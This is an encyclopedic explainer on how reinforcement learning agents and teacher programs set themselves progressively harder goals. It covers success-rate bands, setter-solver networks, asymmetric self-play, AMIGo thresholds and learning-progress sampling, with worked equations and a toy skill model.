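# Self-generated goal escalation in autotelic and automatic-curriculum reinforcement learning

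## How a learning agent can set its own goals

In self-generated goal escalation, a machine learning system sets itself harder goals as it succeeds at easier ones. This occurs in some kinds of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Engineers usually write the program's tasks in advance. In a smaller group of systems, the program picks its own practice goals or a second program invents tasks for it, so engineers do not have to list every skill a robot or software agent might need. Whether a learner trained this way ends up with goals that have no upper limit depends a good deal on what "goal" means in these systems, which is less than it means in ordinary speech.

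### From one reward to many goals

At each step, a reinforcement learning *agent* receives a description of its environment's current situation, the *state*, and selects an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, and one run from a starting state to a stopping point is an *episode*. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over an episode, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

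One example is a simulated robot arm that pushes a block around a table. Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) released it with *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, and many researchers have since used it. The state holds the positions and velocities of the gripper and the block. An action consists of four numbers. Three move the gripper, and the fourth normally opens or closes its fingers but has no effect here, because the pushing task locks them to stop the arm from picking the block up. The arm acts 25 times a second for 50 steps, so an episode takes two seconds. The reward at each step is 0 if the block lies within 5 cm of the target and −1 otherwise. The total reward for an episode is therefore −50 if the block never reaches the target, and −20 if it arrives after 20 steps and stays there.

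If the arm is trained on a single target, it learns only that push, and training has to start again if someone later wants the block in the opposite corner. The remedy is to train one agent on many goals, an approach that goes back to work by Kaelbling in 1993. In its modern form, the policy takes a description of the desired outcome as a second input, and the target changes from episode to episode.

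*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, defines a *goal* as a pair, g = (z, R). The embedding, z, is a compact description of the target; for the block, it is three coordinates. The achievement function, R, takes a state and returns a measure of progress toward that target, which here is 0 inside the 5 cm radius and −1 outside. The definition needs both parts because the policy needs the coordinates as input, but they don't specify how close the block must be to the target.

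The *goal space* is the set of goals a system can represent and select. For the arm, it is every point in some region on the table. A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the current state and goal and returns an action, so one network can push the block to any point it has learned to reach.

Colas and colleagues start from a definition in psychology, where a goal is the mental representation of something that an organism has committed itself to approach or avoid. Little of that commitment remains when the definition is applied to reinforcement learning. The arm's goal is three numbers in the policy's input, and it lasts two seconds before the next episode brings a new one.

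Goals can be more abstract than positions. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) defines 512 goals in Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode. The goals range from collecting one piece of wood to crafting a diamond pickaxe. Many states satisfy the same goal, and a single state can satisfy several goals. The definition of a goal as a pair still applies, because each goal has a label that the policy can take as input and a test that a program can run.

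### One cycle of practice

An *autotelic agent* generates its own goals and its own signal of success. Colas and colleagues proposed the adjective, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end). The *goal generator* is the part of a system that selects or invents the next goal.

Each cycle begins with the arm and the block in some starting position. The goal generator selects a target, such as a point 20 cm to the right of the block. The policy runs for one episode with that target as input, while the agent stores every state and action in memory. The achievement function then gives each stored step a reward of 0 or −1. The agent computes these rewards itself, without a human grader or a reward from the environment, and a learning algorithm uses them to update the policy.

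Early in training most attempts fail, and the algorithm can learn almost nothing from fifty scores of −1 in a row. But suppose the block slid 12 cm to the left. The agent can rescore the attempt as if the target had been where the block stopped, which makes it a success. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer, 2017) gives almost the same example: a learner that tries to push an object to the right and pushes it to the left has learned something about pushing left. This technique is called hindsight relabelling. When Plappert and colleagues trained a standard algorithm with and without it, the version with relabelling was clearly better at pushing, sliding, and picking up objects. Matthews and colleagues extended the idea with a network that learns about all 512 Craftax goals from every step, which ran about 264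 times faster than relabelling each step 512 times.

The last part of the cycle updates the goal generator. Forestier and colleagues train the policy on how well the attempt met the target, and train the generator on a separate score for how worthwhile it was to choose that target, based for instance on how much the arm has recently improved at nearby targets. So the policy is rewarded for putting the block where the current goal specifies, with no extra reward for a harder target. Whether targets get harder over time depends on the generator's rule, and many generators favour targets that the agent reaches only some of the time.

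A generator can also select goals that no agent could reach. Forestier and colleagues describe a robot whose ball can move only inside a 10-by-10 square, while the goal space includes a shift of 100 units in each direction. Such choices are acceptable in their process because even an attempt at an impossible goal produces data about other goals. Selecting an ambitious goal is therefore not evidence that the agent can reach it.

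Colas and colleagues list four things that the agent could learn: how to describe goals, which descriptions are valid, how to choose among them, and how to measure success. To count as autotelic, however, it only has to choose its own goals. An arm that picks its goals at random from a rectangle of points defined by an engineer therefore qualifies, although it is a simple case. In most of the work they survey, engineers had fixed and bounded the goal space in advance, typically as the block positions within the gripper's reach. An arm with that goal space will never select the goal of stacking two blocks, however long it practises, because no point in the space represents a stack.

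### Who chooses the goal

In the simulated robot-arm tasks of Plappert and colleagues, the environment samples a target and supplies it to the agent, though a person could also enter one. Colas and colleagues call such agents externally motivated because the policy takes a goal as input but the agent doesn't choose it. If the agent generated its own goals, it would be autotelic, even if it learned to push objects in the same way.

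A separate program, often a learning program itself, can also act as a teacher that tracks the arm's performance and chooses what it should practise next. Besides changing the target, the teacher can put an obstacle on the table or make the surface slippery, because a task in reinforcement learning includes how the environment behaves as well as the reward.

Whether an agent or a teacher sets the goals depends partly on how one defines the agent. Colas and colleagues point out that many existing systems become autotelic once one counts the goal sampler as part of the agent. They treat Agent57 this way. Before each episode, this game-playing system selects how much weight to give to the game's score and how much to a bonus for exploring, though its designers never called that weight a goal. The choice of definition doesn't affect whether the tasks get harder. It also doesn't determine who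 chooses the goals later, because a goal-conditioned policy takes its goal as an input, and a person can supply that input after training.

### Curiosity without a goal

Methods in which an agent sets its own goals belong to a wider family called intrinsic motivation, a term from psychology for doing something for its own sake. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a reward as intrinsic when it depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime. In *What is intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) classify computer models of intrinsic motivation. Both researchers worked in developmental robotics, where robots are built to study how infants learn.

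*How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, a follow-up paper by Oudeyer and Kaplan, separates knowledge-based models from competence-based ones. Curiosity rewards are knowledge-based. In a common version, the agent predicts its next observation and receives a reward proportional to its error. An arm with this reward would receive it whenever the block slid somewhere unexpected, but it would have no target to reach or miss. A competence-based arm sets a target first, and when time runs out it measures the distance between the target and the result.

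Predicting what will happen in a situation is often only loosely related to being able to change it. An agent controlling an arm may predict perfectly that a very heavy block will stay put and still be unable to move it. Curiosity can lead an agent into increasingly complicated situations, but without a stated target, the agent has no goal whose difficulty one could track. Oudeyer and Kaplan also leave out motives such as the search for food, which hold the body's chemistry at a fixed set-point, because they consider these internal but not intrinsic.

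An early competence-based scheme, proposed when such models were still largely unexplored, already had the two levels of today's autotelic agents, a slow one that chooses goals and a fast one that chooses movements. Forestier and colleagues later generalized the approach as the intrinsically motivated goal exploration process and ran it on a real humanoid robot with two joysticks in front of it. One joystick moved a toy robot, which could push a ball. Without being given a target, the humanoid gradually progressed to using one object to move another.

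More recent work extends the idea to agents that use language. In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) argued for agents that state their goals as sentences, since an agent can recombine familiar words into goals it has never tried. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) places a language-model agent called Eko in an unfamiliar simulated world without instructing it to invent tasks or play, and examines whether it does either anyway.

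### CARL: self-set goals in a cellular automaton

*The Artificial Experimentalist* (Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows the whole arrangement, including the handover to people. Its agent, CARL, acts on Lenia, a continuous relative of Conway's Game of Life. Lenia is a grid of cells, each with a value between 0 and 1, and at every step one rule updates all the cells from the values around them. Under some rules, patterns called solitons form, which hold together and often glide across the grid. Solitons are delicate, and Cvjetko and colleagues show on the project's website that a random disturbance can turn a soliton, dissolve it, transform it into a different one, or make it spread over the entire grid.

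CARL can add or remove a small patch of cell activity at each step. At the start of an episode it samples a goal with three parts: a target for the total activity on the grid (its "mass"), between 0 and 200; a cost per intervention, between 0 and 0.2; and one of 85 update rules. The reward at each step is

r = −√(|M − τ| / N) − c

where M is the current mass, τ the target, and N the number of cells, 4,096 in this experiment. The agent pays the cost c only on steps when it intervenes. Missing the target by 41 units thus costs 0.1 per step, the same as one intervention at c = 0.1.

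This formula has no term for solitons, but the agent can hold a given mass with the least effort by finding a pattern that sustains itself without constant correction. To check for solitons, the researchers let the final grid run untouched for 5,000 steps and looked for a small pattern that had survived. CARL produced solitons most reliably for target masses between 100 and 150. For high targets, it often made several whose masses added up to the target. It also beat simple rules that added or removed mass to reach the same target but could not learn where on the grid to place it.

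A second agent learned to steer existing solitons, with a direction of travel as its goal. On a scale where 1 means perfect alignment with the target direction, it averaged 0.91 for directions it had trained on and 0.81 for new ones. Cvjetko and colleagues then put a soliton in a maze and let people change the target direction while the agent was running. The agent had no information about the maze and had never trained with a goal that changed mid-episode, but it turned the soliton several times in a row while preserving the soliton's shape. However, some solitons broke up or exploded when they hit a wall, and the agent could rarely repair them.

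CARL sets its own goals but does not escalate them. It draws them uniformly from ranges that its designers fixed, so a target mass drawn after two million training steps is no more likely to be hard than the first one. Cvjetko and colleagues mention adapting the sampling to the agent, but only as a possible extension.

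## What rises when goals escalate

*Escalation* is a rise in the absolute difficulty or reach of self-set goals, driven by success on earlier ones. Goals count as self-set whether the agent or a separate teacher generates them. CARL's goals could not escalate this way because it drew them from fixed ranges, regardless of its progress.

A rise in difficulty counts as escalation only if it depends on the learner's progress. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of ordering competition mathematics problems when training language models. The paper's own method escalates because it raises the difficulty only when the model succeeds often enough. Another method raises the difficulty by the same amount at every step. This does not count as escalation, because a model that had learned nothing would receive the same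 harder problems at the same steps.

### Relative and absolute difficulty

*Relative difficulty* is one minus the learner's current success rate on a task. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) uses this measure for an agent that explores small grid worlds. It counts only the last few episodes in each world, after the agent has had time to adapt. A goal that the agent reaches in three attempts out of ten has a relative difficulty of 0.7. If practice raises that to nine out of ten, the relative difficulty falls to 0.1, although the goal hasn't changed.

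*Absolute difficulty* does not change as the learner improves, so researchers have to choose a fixed measure of it, such as the length of the list in a sorting problem. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, wrote 400 programs that generate problems for language models, each with a difficulty level that starts at 0 and has no upper limit. They designed the levels so that a model that can solve harder problems can also solve easier ones. For example, a model that can sort any eleven numbers can also sort any ten. The levels rank problems within one program but can't be compared across programs, so level 5 in sorting is not necessarily as hard as level 5 in integration.

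Competition problems have no natural length to count, so Shi and colleagues had one model, frozen before training began, attempt each problem 128 times and scored the problem by the percentage of failures. The score is relative to that model, but it works as an absolute measure because the model never learns. It cannot exceed 100, so a problem just beyond the reference model gets the same score as one far beyond it. The score also agrees only loosely with human judgement. The reference model solved 86% of the problems that people had put in the easiest of five levels and 53% of those in the hardest, and the correlation between level and success rate was −0.34.

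### Four things that can rise

Goal escalation can mean that goals get harder in absolute terms while staying about equally hard for the agent as it improves, that the system demands more of a single quantity, that the agent covers more of a fixed goal space, or that the goal space itself grows. A system can escalate in several of these ways at once, but each way has different limits.

**Absolute difficulty.** Shi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on problems spread evenly across the difficulty scale. Their method steadily raised the average difficulty of the training problems while the model's success rate stayed near 50%.

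*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) mathematically analyses how a language model trains on a fixed mixture of easy and hard problems. The easy problems become learnable first, and learning them makes slightly harder ones learnable. The problems the model learns from therefore get harder, but this falls outside the definition of escalation because the mixture never changes and no generator selects anything. *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar distinction and leaves out of its survey any easy-to-hard progression that is only a by-product of training.

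Some curricula raise a single quantity, such as speed. In *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning*, Margolis, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a small four-legged robot to run at commanded speeds. Training began with commands between −1 and 1 m/s. When the robot tracked a command well enough, the curriculum added neighbouring commands, 0.5 m/s faster and slower. It widened the range of turning rates in the same way. A robot that faced the full range of speeds from the start learned nothing useful, because its early movements almost never produced fast motion. With the curriculum, a simulated robot reached about 5.5 m/s and the real one 3.9 m/s. The range stopped widening at commands that combined fast running with fast turning, apparently because friction could no longer hold the robot on its curve.

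As with the arm and its block, a harder target brings no extra reward. The usual reward in this kind of training is highest when actual speed equals commanded speed. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which matching the command scores 1 and missing it by 1 m/s in either direction scores about 0.37. A robot told to run at 3 m/s therefore loses reward by running at 4 m/s. If anything in this setup can be said to desire speed, it is the rule that issues the commands.

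Tao and colleagues' own robot is a borderline case of escalation. Its top commanded speed rose from 1 to 6 to 12 m/s during training, and it then reached 13.2 m/s on a treadmill. The designers chose those stages in advance, and it isn't clear how much the increases depended on the robot's success rather than on the plan. The quantity a goal demands can also have a natural limit. In a reaching task that Portelas and colleagues describe, the agent has to get closer to its target as it improves, but the distance can't shrink below zero.

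**Coverage of a fixed goal space.** The robot arm of the previous section might first learn to push its block to nearby points and later to the far corners of the table. Its learning is complete when it can push the block to every point. Pappalardo's agent also has a fixed goal space, though a larger one. Its default goals are counts of each kind of object on a 13-by-13 grid, a format chosen before training. One policy searches for counts that the agent finds hard to produce, and the agent practises those of intermediate difficulty. However much the search improves, it can find only counts that fit on the grid.

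In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot* (Marot, Bi and colleagues, 2026), rising speed is hard to separate from widening coverage. The researchers divided forward speeds and turning rates into a grid of bins and started the robot in the bin for standing still. Consistent success in one bin unlocked the adjacent faster ones, so the top speed demanded of the robot rose as training covered more of the grid. In simulation, the robot needed about 100 million steps to learn to balance and about 3 billion to master the whole grid. Coverage better predicts what happened at the end, when no bins were left to unlock and training drew commands from every bin equally often.

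**The goal space itself.** The arm's goal space would grow if the arm became able to set itself the goal of stacking blocks. Portelas and colleagues point to agents that learn their goal space from images as they explore. In *HERAKLES* (2025), a language-model agent turns each goal it has mastered into a skill that it can use as a step towards later goals. This gives the agent more steps to choose from, but *HERAKLES* assumes that another mechanism has already supplied the goals, so it is only partly an example of a growing goal space. *MAGELLAN* (2025) is also a partial example, because its agent copes with unfamiliar goals that arrive during training but does not invent them.

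Even an agent that invents goals may only be recombining a finite set of elements. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) treats a purpose as a subset of the signals that a system can distinguish. With ten signals, there are at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, subsets. If each new purpose must extend the range already covered, that range can be extended at most ten times. Agents that write their goals in ordinary language have far more possible goals. However, *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), which describes an agent that sets its own tasks, acknowledges that the agent's implementation and standing instructions always constrain those tasks.

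### A steady success rate that pushes tasks upward

Generators that select for intermediate difficulty work as regulators: they measure the success rate, compare it with a target, and adjust the tasks to close the gap. Shi and colleagues wrote theirs as a single line. If T is the target difficulty on their scale of 0 to 100 and R is the model's latest average success rate, the next target is

T′ = clip( T + 50 · tanh( 2(R − 0.5) ) )

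The tanh function prevents very large jumps, and "clip" keeps the result between a minimum and a maximum, such as the easiest and hardest scores in the dataset. The difficulty stays the same at R = 0.5, rises by about 10 points at R = 0.6, and falls by about 10 points at R = 0.4.

This line holds the success rate at 50% and doesn't express a preference for hard problems. As the model learns, its success rate rises above the target, and the rule brings it back down by making the problems harder. Similarly, a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees makes the heating use more fuel as autumn gets colder.

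Researchers choose the target success rate. Shi and colleagues tried 20%, 50% and 80%, and the model learned best at 50%. At 20%, it failed about four problems in five for most of the run, and at 80% it practised mainly on easy ones. *DISCOVER* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) likewise found about 50% best for simulated robots that choose practice goals on the way to one difficult destination. A regulator of the same type makes their goals harder, but only to help them reach that destination, where the process ends, so this is a rather mild form of escalation. Zeng and colleagues instead use a ratchet, which raises the top difficulty level by one when the model correctly answers at least 90% of the problems at that level, and never lowers it.

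### A toy model

A small invented model shows how much the generator's rule matters. It describes no real system. The learner has a single number for skill, s, each task has a single number for difficulty, d, and the chance of success is the logistic function of the gap between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

When skill equals difficulty, the learner's chance of success, p, is 50%. It rises to about 88% when skill is 2 above difficulty and falls to about 12% when skill is 2 below. Skill starts at 0 and grows by 0.1 × p(1 − p) at every step, so the learner gains most from tasks that it completes half the time and almost nothing from tasks that it almost always completes or almost always fails.

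Researchers use p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, to measure how much a task can teach. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) calls this learnability. In *Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) give a reason for using a similar measure. They study a common way of training language models, in which the model answers each question several times and learns from the difference between its right and wrong answers. If the answers are all right or all wrong, there is no difference to learn from. With 16 answers per question, that happens on about one question in 33,000 when p is 50%, and on 61% of questions when p is 97%. Their upper bound on the size of a training update contains the square root of p(1 − p). They offer this as a simplified intuition, not a full theory of learning.

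**Difficulty fixed at 0.** Here p(1 − p) equals 1 / (e^s + 2 + e^−s). Treating the steps as continuous time t, the growth rule becomes

(e^s + 2 + e^−s) ds = 0.1 dt

and integrating both sides from zero gives

e^s − e^−s + 2s = 0.1t

After 400 steps the right-hand side is 40. A skill of 3.5 makes the left-hand side 33.1 − 0.03 + 7, or just over 40, so skill is about 3.5 and success about 97%. Progress has slowed to roughly a ninth of its starting pace, and at this difficulty the learner would need about 220,000 steps to reach a skill of 10.

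When difficulty always equals skill, the gap is zero at every step, so the success rate p stays at 50% and p(1 − p) stays at 0.25. Skill grows by 0.025 per step and reaches 10 after 400 steps.

**Difficulty equal to skill, but capped at 6.** Skill reaches 6 after 6 / 0.025 = 240 steps. From then on the difficulty is fixed, and the equation for fixed difficulty applies to the learner's lead over the cap, x = s − 6, for the remaining 160 steps:

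e^x − e^−x + 2x = 16

The solution is x ≈ 2.4. Skill ends at about 8.4 and success at about 92%.

The learner whose tasks kept pace with it is by far the most able of the three but has the lowest success rate. A beginner with a skill of 0 would complete one of that learner's final tasks about once in 22,000 attempts, yet the learner itself succeeded half the time at the start and still does. A learner can therefore become far more capable without succeeding more often, and anyone who monitors only its success rate will miss the change.

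The exact numbers depend on the growth rule. If the rule used the square root of p(1 − p) instead, skill after 400 steps would be about 6 at fixed difficulty and 20 at matched difficulty, but success would still approach 100% at fixed difficulty and stay at 50% at matched difficulty. The numbers also depend on the regulator's target success rate. Under the original rule, a generator that held success at 90% would bring skill to only 3.6 after 400 steps, barely more than at fixed difficulty, although skill would keep rising at the same rate afterwards.

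The cap makes the goal *satiable* again, meaning that it can be fully met, after which further effort gains nothing. Below the cap, each success leads to a harder task. Once the learner passes the cap, the hardest available task gets easier with practice, success approaches 100%, and there is less and less left to gain. Zeng and colleagues saw this happen in practice when they restricted a model to the two lowest levels of a problem type. The share of problems on which it gave a mixture of right and wrong answers eventually fell to zero, and learning stopped.

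Difficulty does not always keep rising when there is no cap. The toy learner always finds a task of exactly the right difficulty, and its skill has no ceiling, but in the analysis by Huang and colleagues, training stalls on long plateaus wherever the available problems jump sharply in difficulty. Zeng and colleagues set no maximum level, but when they trained four models on 256 of their problem types, the top levels after 400 training steps ranged from 0 to 12.

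## Choosing goals at the edge of ability

The toy learner of the previous section always received a task of exactly the right difficulty. Real goal generators have to find such tasks, often without a parameter that controls difficulty. A sorting problem gets harder as its list gets longer, but the coordinates of a point in a maze don't indicate how hard it is to reach, so the generator has to estimate this from the agent's successes and failures. Researchers had developed the main ways of doing this by 2020, and systems from 2025 and 2026 still build on them.

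### A band of success rates

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced a system called GoalGAN that looks for goals in the set

{ g : 0.1 ≤ p(g) ≤ 0.9 }

where p(g) is the probability that the current policy reaches goal g within the time limit. As with the toy learner, goals outside the band would teach the agent little.

In each round of training in the maze experiments, a neural network called the generator turned random numbers into 200 goals, and the system added 100 goals from earlier rounds so that the agent would not forget them. After the agent had practised, the system checked which goals fell inside the band and retrained the generator to produce more like them. This retraining uses a second network, the discriminator, which learns to score goals inside the band as 1, and to score both goals outside it and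 the generator's own output as −1. The generator learns to produce goals that the discriminator scores as 0, halfway between the two. Training the networks against each other gradually shifts the generator's output towards goals of suitable difficulty.

The band sorts goals only coarsely, because the success rate for most goals comes from at most four attempts. Any rate strictly between 0% and 100% must then lie between 25% and 75%, so Florensa and colleagues point out that any lower limit under 25% and any upper limit over 75% would give practically the same result. In effect, a goal qualifies if the agent has recently both succeeded and failed at it.

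An untrained agent fails at nearly everything, so the generator first learns to copy the places the agent reaches by accident. After that, the goals move outward without any reward for distance. Once the agent masters the nearby points, they leave the band, and points slightly farther away enter it because the agent has begun to reach them occasionally. When a simulated four-legged robot practised on open ground, its goals formed a ring that grew around the starting point. In a maze with several routes, a simpler agent's average success rate over all reachable points was 1.4% in the first round, 53% in the tenth, 78% in the thirtieth and 98% in the hundredth.

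Florensa and colleagues also tried a version that trained the generator on every attempted goal, whether or not it was in the band. Its goals still spread outward because the system adds random noise to each one, but at a pace unrelated to the agent's progress, and the agent learned more slowly. This expansion is not escalation in the sense used here.

GoalGAN stops pushing the agent toward farther goals once the agent can reliably reach every point the maze's walls allow, because no goals are then left in the band of intermediate difficulty.

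### An even spread of difficulty

A band of intermediate difficulty leaves out goals that the agent nearly always or almost never reaches. *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions* (Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) included both. Before each episode, the system draws a number f at random between 0 and 1. A network called the setter then has to produce a goal that the agent, called the solver, would reach with probability f. About a tenth of the requests are therefore for goals the solver should reach less than 10% of the time, and another tenth are for goals it should reach more than 90% of the time.

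The setter needs to know how likely the solver is to succeed, so a third network, the judge, learns to predict this from past results. If J(g) is the judge's estimate for goal g, written as log-odds, the setter tries to minimise

( J(g) − log( f / (1 − f) ) )²

which is zero when the estimate matches the request. Two other terms steer the setter towards goals like those the solver has already reached, even by accident, and towards variety. Without them, the setter could offer the same few goals repeatedly or ask for things that no agent could do.

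Difficulty rises because the requested success rates stay the same while the solver improves, so the setter has to find harder goals to match them. In one test, the solver had to walk to points the setter chose in an L-shaped room. As the solver learned, these points spread out until they filled the room. Once the solver can reliably reach every achievable goal, the setter can no longer meet a request for a 50% success rate.

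GoalGAN did about as well on this walking task. It did worse when the solver had to bring a particular colour, or two colours side by side, into the centre of its view, which sometimes meant carrying one object to another. Most of the colours the setter could choose were impossible to produce in the room, and GoalGAN tended to generate goals that were too easy. Racanière and colleagues suspect that its discriminator used most of its capacity to tell possible goals from impossible ones.

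Matching difficulty to the solver was not always essential. On the two-colour task, removing any of the setter's three terms made results much worse. But in a simpler grid world where the solver combined objects, the terms for variety and resemblance to past successes were enough, and the difficulty term only made results more consistent.

### Rewarding one player for the other's trouble

A generator can also find hard goals without estimating success rates. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017), two policies named Alice and Bob take turns controlling the same agent. Alice acts and then stops. In one version, Bob has to undo what Alice did. In the other, the environment resets and Bob has to reach the state where Alice stopped. Every task in the reset version is possible because Alice has already done it.

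If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

R_B = −γ t_B

R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

where γ is a constant that sets the scale. Bob earns more by being quick, and Alice earns more when Bob is slow. If Bob fails, t_B counts as all the time that was left in the episode.

In a maze experiment, the limit for both players together was 80 steps and γ was 0.1. If Alice carries out a 5-step task that Bob cannot do, Bob uses up the remaining 75 steps and Alice's reward is 0.1 × (75 − 5) = 7. For a 20-step task that Bob cannot do, her reward is only 0.1 × (60 − 20) = 4. For a 5-step task that Bob completes in 5 steps, she gets no reward. Alice therefore gets the most reward from the shortest task that Bob still fails. When Bob learns that task, she no longer gets a reward for it and has to find a slightly longer one.

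The maze contained a light switch, a key switch and a door. Alice's tasks involved none of these at first, then one, then two and then all three. When Alice acted at random, no task involved more than one of them.

The rewards also limit how long Alice's tasks can be. She is rewarded only if Bob takes longer than she does, and they share 80 steps, so a rewarded task must take her fewer than 40. Allowing more steps would raise this limit but not remove it.

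Bob's improvement also ends the contest. Sukhbaatar and colleagues show this for a small, predictable world in which each policy is a complete table of actions. Suppose neither player can do better unless the other changes. Alice must then be earning no reward, because she earns one only on tasks that take Bob longer than her, and Bob could improve on those by learning a faster route. Bob must also know the fastest route between every pair of states, because if he were slow on a task Alice never set, she could earn a reward by setting it.

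With neural networks, the contest can stop well before that point. Alice does best by repeating whichever single task earns the most reward, since she gets no credit for variety. When the agent was a simulated swimming worm, Alice came to favour one direction, so Bob mostly learned to swim that way.

### A threshold that goes up after ten successes

*Learning with AMIGo* (Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2020) gives the most explicit rule for escalation. Its agent operates in grid worlds with rooms, keys and locked doors, and has two parts, a teacher and a student. The teacher chooses a tile on the grid, and the student has to change what is on that tile, for example by walking onto it, picking up a key or opening a door.

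The teacher receives a reward of +0.7 if the student reaches the goal in at least t* steps, and −0.3 if the student reaches it in fewer steps or never reaches it. The threshold t* increases by 1 whenever the student reaches a goal in more than t* steps ten times in a row.

In early experiments, goals got harder even when the threshold was fixed. The student gets faster with practice, so a tile that used to take twelve steps may soon take eight. If the threshold is ten, the teacher now loses reward for choosing that tile and has to choose a harder goal. But the best fixed threshold differed between environments, so the researchers let the threshold rise during training.

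The student gets less reward for goals that take longer to reach. Its reward for reaching a tile is 1 − 0.9 t/t_max, where t is the number of steps taken and t_max is the length of the episode. Reaching a goal after a tenth of the episode earns 0.91, and reaching one after nine tenths earns only 0.19. The student is the policy that acts in the world, and it would earn more if the goals stayed easy, so only the teacher's reward and the threshold drive the goals to become harder.

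In the most difficult of six test environments, the teacher began with nearby tiles, moved on to tiles in other rooms and behind doors, and later chose goals that required the student to clear obstacles. After the student had succeeded for a while, the teacher's reward fell until the teacher found harder goals. The teacher and student also each received a reward when the student completed the environment's own task, such as fetching a ball from a locked room. At the end of training, the average score on that task, out of a maximum of about 1, was 0.54, 0.44 and 0.17 in the three hardest environments. The six other methods tested scored zero in all three, except for two that scored 0.23 and 0.19 in the easiest of them. Asymmetric self-play scored zero in all six environments, although it had worked in simpler grids.

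Results varied widely around these averages, and in the hardest environment only one run in five learned the task. When Campero and colleagues stopped giving the teacher the external reward, the agent learned nothing useful for the main task in four of the six environments. An escalating threshold alone was not enough to lead the agent to the behaviour the researchers wanted.

The rule only raises the threshold t*, which can never exceed the length of an episode because the student has to succeed in more than t* steps. The threshold may stop rising sooner if the student becomes so quick that no tile on the grid takes more than t* steps to reach. The teacher then loses 0.3 whatever goal it proposes.

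A curriculum can also raise and lower difficulty many times in a single run. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) arranges training environments in paths from easier to harder, for instance by adding obstacles one at a time. Training moves along a path only when the agent's average reward in the current environment is high enough. It returns to an easy environment and begins another path when it reaches the end of the current one or the agent fails too many times.

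### Goals that depend on luck

GoalGAN uses a mixed record of success and failure as a sign that practice will help. This relies on the explicit assumption by Florensa and colleagues that if the agent can reach a goal at all, some policy reaches it reliably. The assumption is reasonable for reaching a point in a maze but false for making a tossed coin land heads up. The agent will succeed at the coin toss about half the time no matter how long it practises, so the goal will stay in the middle of the band.

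A remedy from developmental robotics is to measure *learning progress*, which is how much the success rate is changing, instead of the success rate itself. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018) used learning progress in *CURIOUS* to train a simulated robot arm on four kinds of goal: reaching a point, pushing a cube, picking a cube up and placing it somewhere, and stacking one cube on another. They could also add impossible goals, such as pushing a cube that was out of reach.

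In about a tenth of its episodes, the arm tests itself on a randomly chosen kind of goal. Its competence at kind i, written C_i, is the share of successes in the last l tests of that kind. Learning progress is the difference between this share and the share in the l tests before those:

LP_i = C_i(now) − C_i(l tests ago)

The system then has to decide what to practise. This is an example of a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly chooses among several machines without knowing what each will pay. Here the payoff of a kind of goal is its recent progress, and the system chooses kind i with probability

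P_i = ε / N + (1 − ε) · |LP_i| / Σ_j |LP_j|

where N is the number of kinds. The fraction ε of choices is purely random, so that the arm occasionally checks goals that seemed finished or hopeless. The rest are in proportion to progress. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the change counts. A skill that is getting worse therefore attracts practice too, which helps the arm recover what it is forgetting. Having chosen a kind of goal, the system picks the exact target at random.

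An invented example with four goals shows how this differs from a band. The agent has mastered one goal and is improving at another. The third depends on a coin toss, and the fourth is impossible. The last column uses ε = 0.2.

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | In the 10–90% band? | Size of learning progress | Share of practice under learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
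| Mastered | 100% | 100% | No | 0 | 5% |
| Improving | 30% | 50% | Yes | 0.2 | 85% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | Yes | 0 | 5% |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | No | 0 | 5% |

If a generator samples evenly from the success-rate band, the agent spends half its practice on the coin toss. Once the agent's success rate on the improving goal passes 90%, that goal leaves the band and the agent practices only the coin toss. A generator that selects goals by learning progress picks the coin toss only when it chooses at random.

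A variant multiplies progress by the failure rate, giving each goal the weight (1 − C_i) · |LP_i|. In the example, the improving goal's weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the others' weights are still zero, so the shares don't change. The variant matters when several goals are changing at once. Suppose success on one goal has risen from 0% to 10%, while success on another has fallen from 100% to 90%. Both changes are 0.1 in size, but the weights are 0.09 and 0.01. The variant favours goals that the agent still mostly fails, but does less to stop it from forgetting old ones.

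The table assumes that the agent knows its true success rates. In practice it has to estimate them, and chance differences between estimates can look like progress. Two batches of ten fair coin tosses differ in their share of heads by about 0.18 on average, nearly as much as the real improvement of 0.2 in the example. With batches of 100, the average difference is about 0.06. Learning progress is therefore much less likely than a band to favor goals at which the agent can't improve, but only if the agent tests itself often enough.

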